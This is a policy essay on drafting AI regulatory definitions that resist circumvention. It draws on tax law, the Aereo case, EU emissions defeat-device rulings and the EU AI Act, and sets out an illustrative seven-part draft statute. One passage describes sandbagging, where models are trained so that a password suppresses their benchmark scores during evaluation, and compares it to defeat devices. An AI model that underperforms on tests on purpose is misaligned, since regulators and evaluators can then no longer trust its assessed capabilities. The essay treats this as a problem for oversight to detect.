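
### Stating the law's purpose

Courts can apply a law's purpose more reliably if legislators have written it down. Nagato recommends doing this in Japanese tax law, partly because of a 2005 Supreme Court decision on foreign tax credits. The court refused a credit because the taxpayer's scheme was far removed from the credit's purpose, according to Chambers' *International Tax 2026* (2026). One critic objected that the judges hadn't cited clear legislative records of that purpose.

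A statement of purpose helps settle a dispute only if it favours one side. The EU AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and to promote innovation, as Yew and colleagues describe. If a bank switches to logistic regression to avoid the Act, the first aim suggests the Act should still apply, but the second may suggest it shouldn't.

Narrower statements of purpose are more useful. A hiring law could specify whether it is meant to prevent biased rankings or rankings that nobody can inspect, which would settle whether the scorecard defeats the law's purpose.

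### Fair notice

General anti-avoidance rules in tax are vague, but a taxpayer who loses a case under one usually owes money rather than going to prison. American courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules than in criminal ones, especially in rules for businesses, which can take legal advice.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down as too vague part of a law that lengthened prison terms for people with earlier convictions. That part covered crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The September 2026 superintelligence bill has a similar weakness, because it combines prison sentences with a ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence.

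The comparison isn't exact, because the sentencing law made judges estimate the risk of an imagined typical crime, while a prosecutor under the bill could point to an actual system. The court didn't object in general to laws that apply a risk standard to what a person actually did. But experts have no agreed way to estimate the chance that a given system will lead to superintelligence, so a developer might not know in advance whether it was committing a crime.

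European human rights law also requires criminal offences to be foreseeable, but function-based definitions can meet that requirement. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager challenged his conviction for selling products, such as vitamin C, that only pharmacies could sell. French law defined medicines partly by their effect on the body, and French courts had disagreed about borderline products. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation because a professional could be expected to take advice about the risk.

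Hernandez wants strict liability and penalties that even rich companies would fear. A law that combined these with prison sentences would probably need more precise wording than a general anti-avoidance rule in tax law, at least in the United States.

### Precedents and inspectors

Tax officials can draw on far more experience than AI regulators can. In Patel's case, the US Tax Court could compare his insurance companies with a similar arrangement from 1995. An EU official deciding whether a table of scores taken from a trained model is an AI system has to rely mainly on non-binding guidelines.

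Tax authorities also have established ways to investigate. According to Chambers, Japanese examiners can demand a company's records and question its customers, and most audits take one to six months. By contrast, New York City's agency missed most of the potential violations of the hiring law that state auditors later found. An agency that misses ordinary violations is unlikely to detect subtle avoidance, even with a general anti-avoidance clause to enforce.

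Specialist judges may matter less. Japan's appeal courts and Supreme Court generally have no tax specialists, yet they decide complicated avoidance cases.

### Aereo's thousands of antennas

Some technology laws already define what they cover by function or ban circumvention, and their record is more directly relevant to AI than tax law's. American copyright law gives the owner of a television programme the right to perform it publicly, which includes transmitting it to the public "by means of any device or process". Aereo, a company that streamed broadcast television over the internet, designed its system so that its transmissions would not count as public performances.

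According to the Supreme Court's opinion, when a subscriber chose a programme, Aereo assigned that person a dime-sized antenna, saved a personal copy of the broadcast and streamed it a few seconds later. Two people watching the same programme used separate antennas and copies. Aereo argued that each stream was private and that its subscribers, not the company, performed the programmes.

A federal appeals court sided with Aereo in 2013, though a dissenting judge saw no sound technical reason to use thousands of small antennas instead of one large one. The Supreme Court ruled against the company 6–3 in June 2014, according to Willamette Law Online's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Aereo, Inc* (2014).

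The majority relied on the law's history. Congress had rewritten the Copyright Act in 1976 to cover early cable systems, after the court twice held that they weren't performing the programmes they carried. Aereo's service was very similar to those systems, except that its equipment did nothing until a subscriber chose a programme. The majority thought this difference meant nothing to viewers or broadcasters. In his dissent, Justice Scalia mocked this reasoning as a "looks-like-cable-TV" test and thought Congress should close any loophole.

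The ruling shows that a court can apply a function-based definition to a new design without an amendment. But the judges had unusually good evidence of what Congress intended, because Congress had already overruled the court on nearly the same service. An AI law passed in a hurry may leave no comparable evidence.

The result was also hard for Aereo to predict, because it had modelled its system on one that an appeals court approved in 2008. Aereo had operated for more than two years when it lost. It then asked for the licence available to cable companies, but the Copyright Office and a federal judge refused, and it filed for bankruptcy in November 2014.

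### Emissions defeat devices

EU car law deals with a problem that AI regulators also face: products that behave better during tests. A 2007 regulation bans defeat devices, which it defines as any element of design that senses conditions such as temperature or speed and makes the emission controls less effective in normal driving. The definition covers any technique, and officials don't have to prove that the manufacturer meant to cheat.

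Volkswagen nevertheless sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that recognised the official laboratory test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. The ban applied in Europe, but authorities there relied on that laboratory test. In 2014, researchers in West Virginia published emissions measurements taken on the road, and American regulators made the cheating public the next year. The EU began requiring road tests in 2017.

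The EU's Court of Justice has since enforced the ban strictly. In 2020 it ruled that software of this kind is a defeat device, and that manufacturers can't justify it on the grounds that it reduces engine wear. In 2022 it considered cars whose exhaust treatment worked fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. The regulation allows a defeat device needed to protect the engine from damage, but the court held that this exception can't cover a device that would operate for most of the year. In 2023 it ruled that buyers must be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer.

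The manufacturers had a genuine engineering reason for the temperature limits, since recirculating exhaust gas in the cold can clog parts. That reason might have protected them under a tax-style purpose test. The regulation instead classifies a device by what it does and allows only a few specific exceptions. This approach is also better for AI, because developers will usually have some good reason for a design.

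### Article 13 and recital 22

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, expressly prohibits circumvention. Platforms that exceed certain thresholds, such as 45 million monthly users in the EU, can become "gatekeepers" with extra duties. Article 13 forbids companies to split their services by contractual, technical or other means to escape the thresholds. It also forbids gatekeepers to undermine their duties in any way, including through interface design. If a gatekeeper tries to do this, the European Commission can specify what it must do to comply.

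The ban on splitting services still requires proof of purpose, but the ban on undermining duties depends on effect. There is little evidence yet of how far either ban extends. The Commission imposed its first fines under the act, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta in April 2025, for breaking specific duties. A broad clause is also easier to enforce against the few gatekeepers the Commission watches than it would be against every company that uses AI.

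The EU AI Act has no equally broad clause. Recital 22 explains that the Act should apply to systems run abroad if their output is intended for use in the EU, so that companies can't avoid the Act. For example, a European company might hire a foreign one to run a high-risk system and send back only the results. The recital isn't binding, but Article 2 is, and it covers foreign providers and deployers if the output "is used in the Union".

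Yew and colleagues think companies still have opportunities to escape the Act by moving, though they note that some commentators see these provisions as a way to prevent this. It is unclear, for example, whether an employee who acts on a model's output outside the EU has used it "in the Union". Recital 22 supports a broad reading of those words, but if a court found the words clear, it could not use a recital to override them.

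## How could a capability definition that resists redesign be drafted?

A legislature that expects companies to redesign their products to avoid regulation can combine several kinds of definition, so that a system outside one may still fall under another. Most proposals start from training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), from the Institute for Law and AI, recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. In *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the same institute called capability evaluations a promising complement to compute thresholds. It also recommended looking for a definition that tracks risk, resists circumvention, and is clear and flexible.

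### A draft in seven parts

The draft below is an illustration and doesn't come from any law. It concerns two capabilities, breaking into computer networks and tracking people in public. It specifies only which systems the law would cover, not what their developers must do.

1. Numerical trigger: A developer must notify the agency within two weeks of learning that a system will take more than 10^25 training operations, or more than $100 million, to develop. The agency will presume that the law covers the system unless the developer shows that it fails the functional test.
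2. Functional test: The law covers a system, however its developer built it, if a competent user with $50,000 and one month could use it to (a) complete at least half of the official simulated network break-ins, or (b) pick out a chosen person in public from video, by any feature, soon enough for someone to stop that person nearby.
3. Adding up: Training and spending by affiliates and partners count as the developer's own, including on teacher models and discarded versions. Free public resources don't count, unless the same developer released them in the previous six months. Models, software and people that work together to produce one result are one system.
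4. Purpose: This law is meant to stop the listed abilities from spreading without safeguards. It is not meant to discourage smaller or cheaper systems that lack them.
5. Anti-circumvention: The agency may disregard any feature that lowers a system's results in official tests but not in ordinary use. It may also disregard a change of timing, human approval, label or ownership that leaves a listed ability substantially intact.
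6. Safe harbour and rulings: A developer may treat a system as outside the law if it runs the official tests in full, keeps the records, and finds that the system completes no more than a quarter of the break-ins and can't track people. Any developer may ask for a ruling, which the agency must give within 60 days.
7. Disclosure: A developer must report a design within 30 days if its own documents give this law as a reason for choosing it, or if the system comes within 30% of either figure in the numerical trigger. A report doesn't by itself bring the system under the law.

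### The trigger and the functional test

The numerical trigger determines which systems the agency examines first and who bears the burden of proof. The developer must show that a system above the threshold lacks the abilities, while the agency must show that a system below it has them. The two-week deadline comes from the EU AI Act. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggest adapting it to cover heavy fine-tuning as well.

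The draft counts money as well as compute because a developer can substitute one for the other. A developer can pay people to write text, which is expensive but takes no compute, or generate it cheaply using a lot of compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) therefore recommends two separate thresholds, either of which triggers a duty.

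The functional test's budget of $50,000 and one month covers everything a determined user might try, such as better instructions, extra software, retraining and longer running time. A fixed budget is easier to apply than the 2023 executive order's phrase "easily modified". It also accounts for gains from using more compute on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26. They want regulators to count compute at the time of use too, but a developer often can't know how long its customers will run a model. The fixed budget avoids that problem. Falling prices will let the same $50,000 buy more attempts each year, so more systems would pass the test without any change in its wording. That may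 be the right result, because attackers' budgets would go further too.

The test sets fixed tasks instead of comparing a system with others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. That is a reasonable way to choose whom to audit, but like the EU's "high-impact capabilities", it depends on how a system compares with others and doesn't measure how dangerous the system is.

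The draft does copy that definition in covering systems as well as models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) limits "model" to the trained parameters and their architecture, and argues that the boundary between model and system matters only because every duty should be assigned to one or the other. Testing whatever a user can operate makes the boundary less important.

### What to add together

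Most of the adding-up rule comes from Casper and colleagues, who would count everything a developer spends on a project, including on teacher models and on versions it trained and discarded. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended leaving out the discarded versions. The EU's guidelines don't count a teacher's training, so the draft is stricter than current European practice.

Casper and colleagues exempt free public resources because anyone can use them and the amount of compute that went into them may be unknown. They suggest the six-month exception because a company could otherwise publish a half-trained model, download it again and restart the compute count at zero. A company could still get around the exception by waiting seven months, but its model would then be seven months older.

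Their main example of narrow counting is DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported a cost of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, the reasoning model V3 had learned from. The example is less clear than they suggest, because DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's own base model. A rule that counts the training of teacher models therefore has to specify that each operation counts only once.

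Pistillo and Villalobos would ignore fine-tuning until it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, the point at which they expect a measurable gain in general ability. Their reason is partly practical, since at the end of 2024 the website Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama, far more than any regulator could check. But they acknowledge that one method greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. The draft has no such cut-off. A hobbyist who retrains a free model counts only the new training, which will be far below 10^25 operations, but the functional test still applies if a small change produces a dangerous ability.

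### Safe harbours and advance rulings

The safe harbour applies to systems that complete up to a quarter of the break-ins, and the law covers those that complete at least half. A developer whose own tests put its system between those figures is outside the law on those results, but a more skilled tester might get a higher score. These developers therefore have the most reason to ask for a ruling.

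The closest thing in EU law is a provider's right to argue that its model isn't dangerous despite exceeding the compute threshold. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, the provider has the burden of proof, and the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, it treats the model as posing systemic risk from the moment the model met the legal conditions, so the provider has no protection while it waits for a decision.

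Tax authorities have issued advance rulings for decades. An IRS private ruling protects only the taxpayer who requested it, and only if the facts in the request were accurate and complete. Officials can be too generous. In 2016 the European Commission decided that two Irish tax rulings had given Apple illegal state aid, and in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that Ireland had to recover about €13 billion. An AI agency should publish its rulings, with trade secrets removed, so that competitors and researchers can challenge them.

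An agency also has to promise less in an AI ruling than in a tax ruling, because a mistake could leave a dangerous tool in circulation. It could promise not to penalise a developer for relying on a ruling, while keeping the power to require safeguards as soon as new evidence appears.

A developer might submit a weakened version of its model for testing. Yew and colleagues call this sandbagging, and cite an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4 and Claude models so that a password controlled their benchmark scores. The anti-circumvention clause lets the agency ignore such a feature, much as EU car law bans defeat devices. The agency would have to compare official test results with what customers achieve to find the feature.

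The disclosure duty lets the agency look for these problems early. Companies can avoid the part of the duty that depends on their documents by not writing down their reasons, so the 30% margin will probably produce most of the reports. Casper and colleagues would also require an itemised account that an auditor can check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption.

### Five invented systems

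| System | What decides the case | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model distilled from a larger one | Adding-up rule, then functional test | Covered | Training records for both models, test results |
| Six small models working as one | Functional test | Covered if somebody supplies the combination | Tests of the assembled system |
| Break-in tool with a token human sign-off | Functional test | Covered | Approval logs, tests without the reviewer |
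| Tracking system that waits ten minutes | Functional test | Probably covered | Field trials with volunteers |
| Cheaper architecture with no dangerous ability | Safe harbour | Not covered | The developer's own test records |

The distilled model is the 200-billion-parameter student described earlier. Its training took 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the trigger. Its developer also trained the teacher, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the combined count is about 13 times the trigger. The developer must therefore show that the student lacks the listed abilities, but it can't, because the student completes 58% of the break-ins.

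The case is harder if the student learned from free text that another company's model had written. The count falls back to 9.6 × 10^24 operations, and the agency has to prove that the model has the ability. The agency would at least know about the model, because the developer must report anything within 30% of the trigger. The developer wouldn't have to report a student trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, and the agency might not hear of it until somebody had used it in an attack. The draft is weakest against small, capable models from companies that the agency isn't watching.

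Pistillo and Villalobos instead propose adjusting a reused model's compute for savings of up to about tenfold. But the savings in their examples vary widely. In one comparison, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. A student model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations would count as 5 × 10^24 at that rate and 2 × 10^25 at the tenfold rate, so the choice of multiplier would decide whether the law applied.

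The second system combines six models, each trained with 3 × 10^24 operations. If one company trained all six, the total is 1.8 × 10^25 operations and the presumption applies. If the company instead downloaded them free from six unrelated developers, none of that compute counts, and only the functional test can bring the system under the law.

Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a combination of six open models that beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, although each was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. This is weaker evidence against that threshold than it sounds, because Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model that had crossed 10^26 by the end of 2024. And AlpacaEval measures which answers a judging model prefers, not whether a system can do anything dangerous. Still, the result shows that testing each component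 separately can understate what they do together. The draft doesn't adequately cover customers who connect the six models themselves with free software, because no company supplies the finished system.

The break-in tool finds a weakness, writes the attack and waits for an employee to click "approve" at each step. Suppose the logs show that the employee approved 4,980 of 5,000 steps, taking an average of three seconds per step. The agency then reruns the exercises with automatic approval, and the score falls from 55% to 54%. The employee adds almost nothing, so the law covers the tool. If the score had fallen to 20%, most of the skill would have been the employee's, and the law probably should not cover the tool.

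A compute trigger alone would miss the tracking system, because a model that matches faces or clothing needs only a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations. The supplier holds each match for ten minutes and says the system no longer works in real time, but the draft doesn't use the term "real time". A person walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers about 800 metres in ten minutes, so officers may well still find them. The agency could test this by asking officers to find volunteers after various delays.

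It would then have to decide how many volunteers the officers must find for the delay to count as too short. If it publishes that number, suppliers can make the delay just long enough that officers find fewer. The draft doesn't cover a system that waits until the next day, so legislators who want to cover delayed identification have to add it as a separate ability.

The last system is a language tutor. Its developer found an architecture that needs 8 × 10^24 operations where a conventional one would have needed 4 × 10^25, and the tutor completes 3% of the break-ins. The developer files a short report because the operation count is within 30% of the trigger, and the safe harbour protects it after that. The result would be the same if the developer had written in an email that the new design "also keeps us out of the Act", because the anti-circumvention clause applies only if a listed ability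 remains. But if the tutor had completed 30% of the break-ins, the developer might have waited up to 60 days for a ruling before it felt safe to release a harmless product.

### Where the draft covers too much

The functional test could cover most leading general-purpose models. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so completing half of a set of simulated break-ins may not be unusual for such models. A shop's customer-service chatbot that runs on one of them might also meet the test if a user with $50,000 could get around its restrictions. Thousands of shops would then be operating covered systems.

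Raising the pass mark would help only until models improved again. A better solution is to put the main duties on the company that supplies the ability and let businesses that build on its model rely on its compliance, unless they remove the model's safeguards. Security companies are harder to accommodate because they use the same ability to find weaknesses in their clients' networks. They would need either lighter duties or a licence.

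### Who may change the definition in the United States

The draft's figures and exercises will go out of date, so someone needs the power to update them. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, an agency's definition is safest if Congress has expressly authorised it, and the authorisation has to be broad enough to cover future technology. Bullock and colleagues imagine a statute that lets BIS set the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. In their example, BIS uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test when developers find a way to build very capable systems with little compute.

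A court might reject the new test under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency can decide a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used that name in 2022, when it struck down a rule on carbon emissions from power plants. In the imagined case, a judge could find that the phrase "technical conditions" didn't clearly allow BIS to replace an objective number with a judgment about ability.

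Congress can't solve this by giving the agency unlimited discretion, because it may not hand over its power to legislate. But in practice the limit is loose. A statute needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. In 2025 the Court declined to adopt a stricter test.

An updating clause could therefore read: "The agency may by rule change the figures, exercises, pass marks and test budget, and may add or replace technical and capability measures. Only Congress may add an ability." This expressly permits the change that BIS wanted to make in the example and leaves the main policy choice to elected legislators. But Congress would have to act again if a new danger appeared, such as a system that is very good at manipulating voters.

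Congress could also speed up updates by shortening the usual public comment period or setting a deadline for the final rule. Agencies can skip some steps on their own for "good cause", as BIS did in October 2023 when it waived the normal 30-day wait for a rule on AI chips. But comments can reveal mistakes in a test, and skipping them gives companies another ground to sue.

### The Commission's power to change the EU threshold

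The European Commission already has express power to amend the AI Act's compute threshold and supplement its benchmarks. Under the official text of *Article 51*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, it "shall adopt delegated acts" to do so when technological progress makes this necessary. Parliament or the member states can block such an act within three months, a period they can extend. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), delegated acts can change only the non-essential elements of a law. Because the Act already makes high-impact capabilities the legal test, a new benchmark would probably count as non-essential, but a new category of forbidden ability probably wouldn't.

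The power to update the threshold hasn't led to quick changes. In July 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission put a review on its list for 2026. By April it still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of late July.

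Regular review dates would make it harder to put off the decision. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose scheduled reviews with expert advice, and Casper and colleagues suggest a review every three or six months. A functional test could also make the threshold less contentious. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 today, the presumption would no longer apply to a dangerous model at 5 × 10^25, but under the draft the law would still cover that model if it met the functional test.

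That depends on having people to run the tests. Stan puts the EU's evaluation unit at 36 staff. If two people spent three weeks on each system, testing 100 systems a year would take 600 person-weeks, or about 13 full-time employees. This is possible, but it would occupy more than a third of the unit, not counting the staff needed to check compute records and answer requests for rulings.

### Yew and colleagues' remedies

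Yew and colleagues suggest changes to the EU AI Act and its technical standards rather than a new definition. Several of these changes have a close equivalent in the draft.

| Problem | Remedy in Yew and colleagues | Equivalent in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human or software wrappers around a model | State expressly that they remain in scope | Functional test |
| Choosing benchmarks that make a model look weak | Standards that name suitable benchmarks | Official exercises |
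| Training spread over many devices | A standard method for counting operations | Adding-up rule, if it allows estimates |
| Companies that classify their own systems | Assessment by independent third parties | Presumption above the trigger and testing by the agency |
| Open-source releases of little use to others | Standards for what counts as an open release | None |

Their approach is easier to adopt because it uses existing EU powers and institutions. A company that follows an official technical standard is presumed to comply with the Act, much as under a safe harbour. Independent assessors would also reduce the workload of a small public unit, although the Act's recitals recommend limiting the assessors' role while they gain experience.

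Standards have drawbacks too. European standards bodies were late with the standards for high-risk systems, which was one reason for the 2026 postponement. Companies also help write standards, and Yew and colleagues exclude attempts to influence that process from their taxonomy. Their explicit statement about wrappers would address the two methods they describe, but a company could look for another. The draft's functional test doesn't need a list of methods, though it costs more to apply.

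Yew and colleagues also mention a more drastic proposal by other scholars to turn the AI Act into an "Algorithms Act" or "Software Act" that covers conventional programs. This would remove most disputes about whether a product is AI, but it would also cover the spreadsheets that legislators deliberately left out. Yew and colleagues doubt that the public would support it.

### The case for a plain number

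People who put certainty first would keep the numerical trigger and drop most of the rest. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute is easy to calculate and relatively hard to circumvent, because using less generally produces a less capable model. The distillation results weaken the claim that compute is hard to circumvent but don't refute it, since the leading developers still use very large training runs. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which favors a definition based on performance, acknowledges that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

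A start-up can work out its training compute in an afternoon. But under the draft, a careful start-up well below the trigger might still pay for the official tests to be sure that the law didn't cover it. If 2,000 developers each spent $50,000 on this, they would spend $100 million in total, mostly to confirm that harmless systems were harmless. Large fines would encourage this caution. In the EU, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

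A compute threshold also limits officials' discretion, because anyone who has the training records can check an agency's decision. The draft's agency would choose the exercises, set the pass mark and decide who gets a ruling, so it could favour a national champion or punish a company that had criticised the government.

Supporters of a purely numerical threshold can respond to avoidance by lowering the threshold and revising it often. A threshold of 10^24 operations would cover the student model trained with 5 × 10^24, which the agency might otherwise never notice. It would also cover the language tutor and many similar products. If the duties were light, such as a one-page notification, the developers of these products might still prefer a low threshold to a vaguer law. A low threshold is a worse solution if the law imposes heavy duties or bans a system outright.

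The two approaches would look much the same at first, because nobody can pass or fail the break-in test until the agency publishes its official exercises. Until then, the law would depend mainly on the compute and spending figures. A legislature could put the trigger, the adding-up rule and the disclosure duty into force immediately and delay the break-in test until independent testers had shown they could get similar results from the same system.
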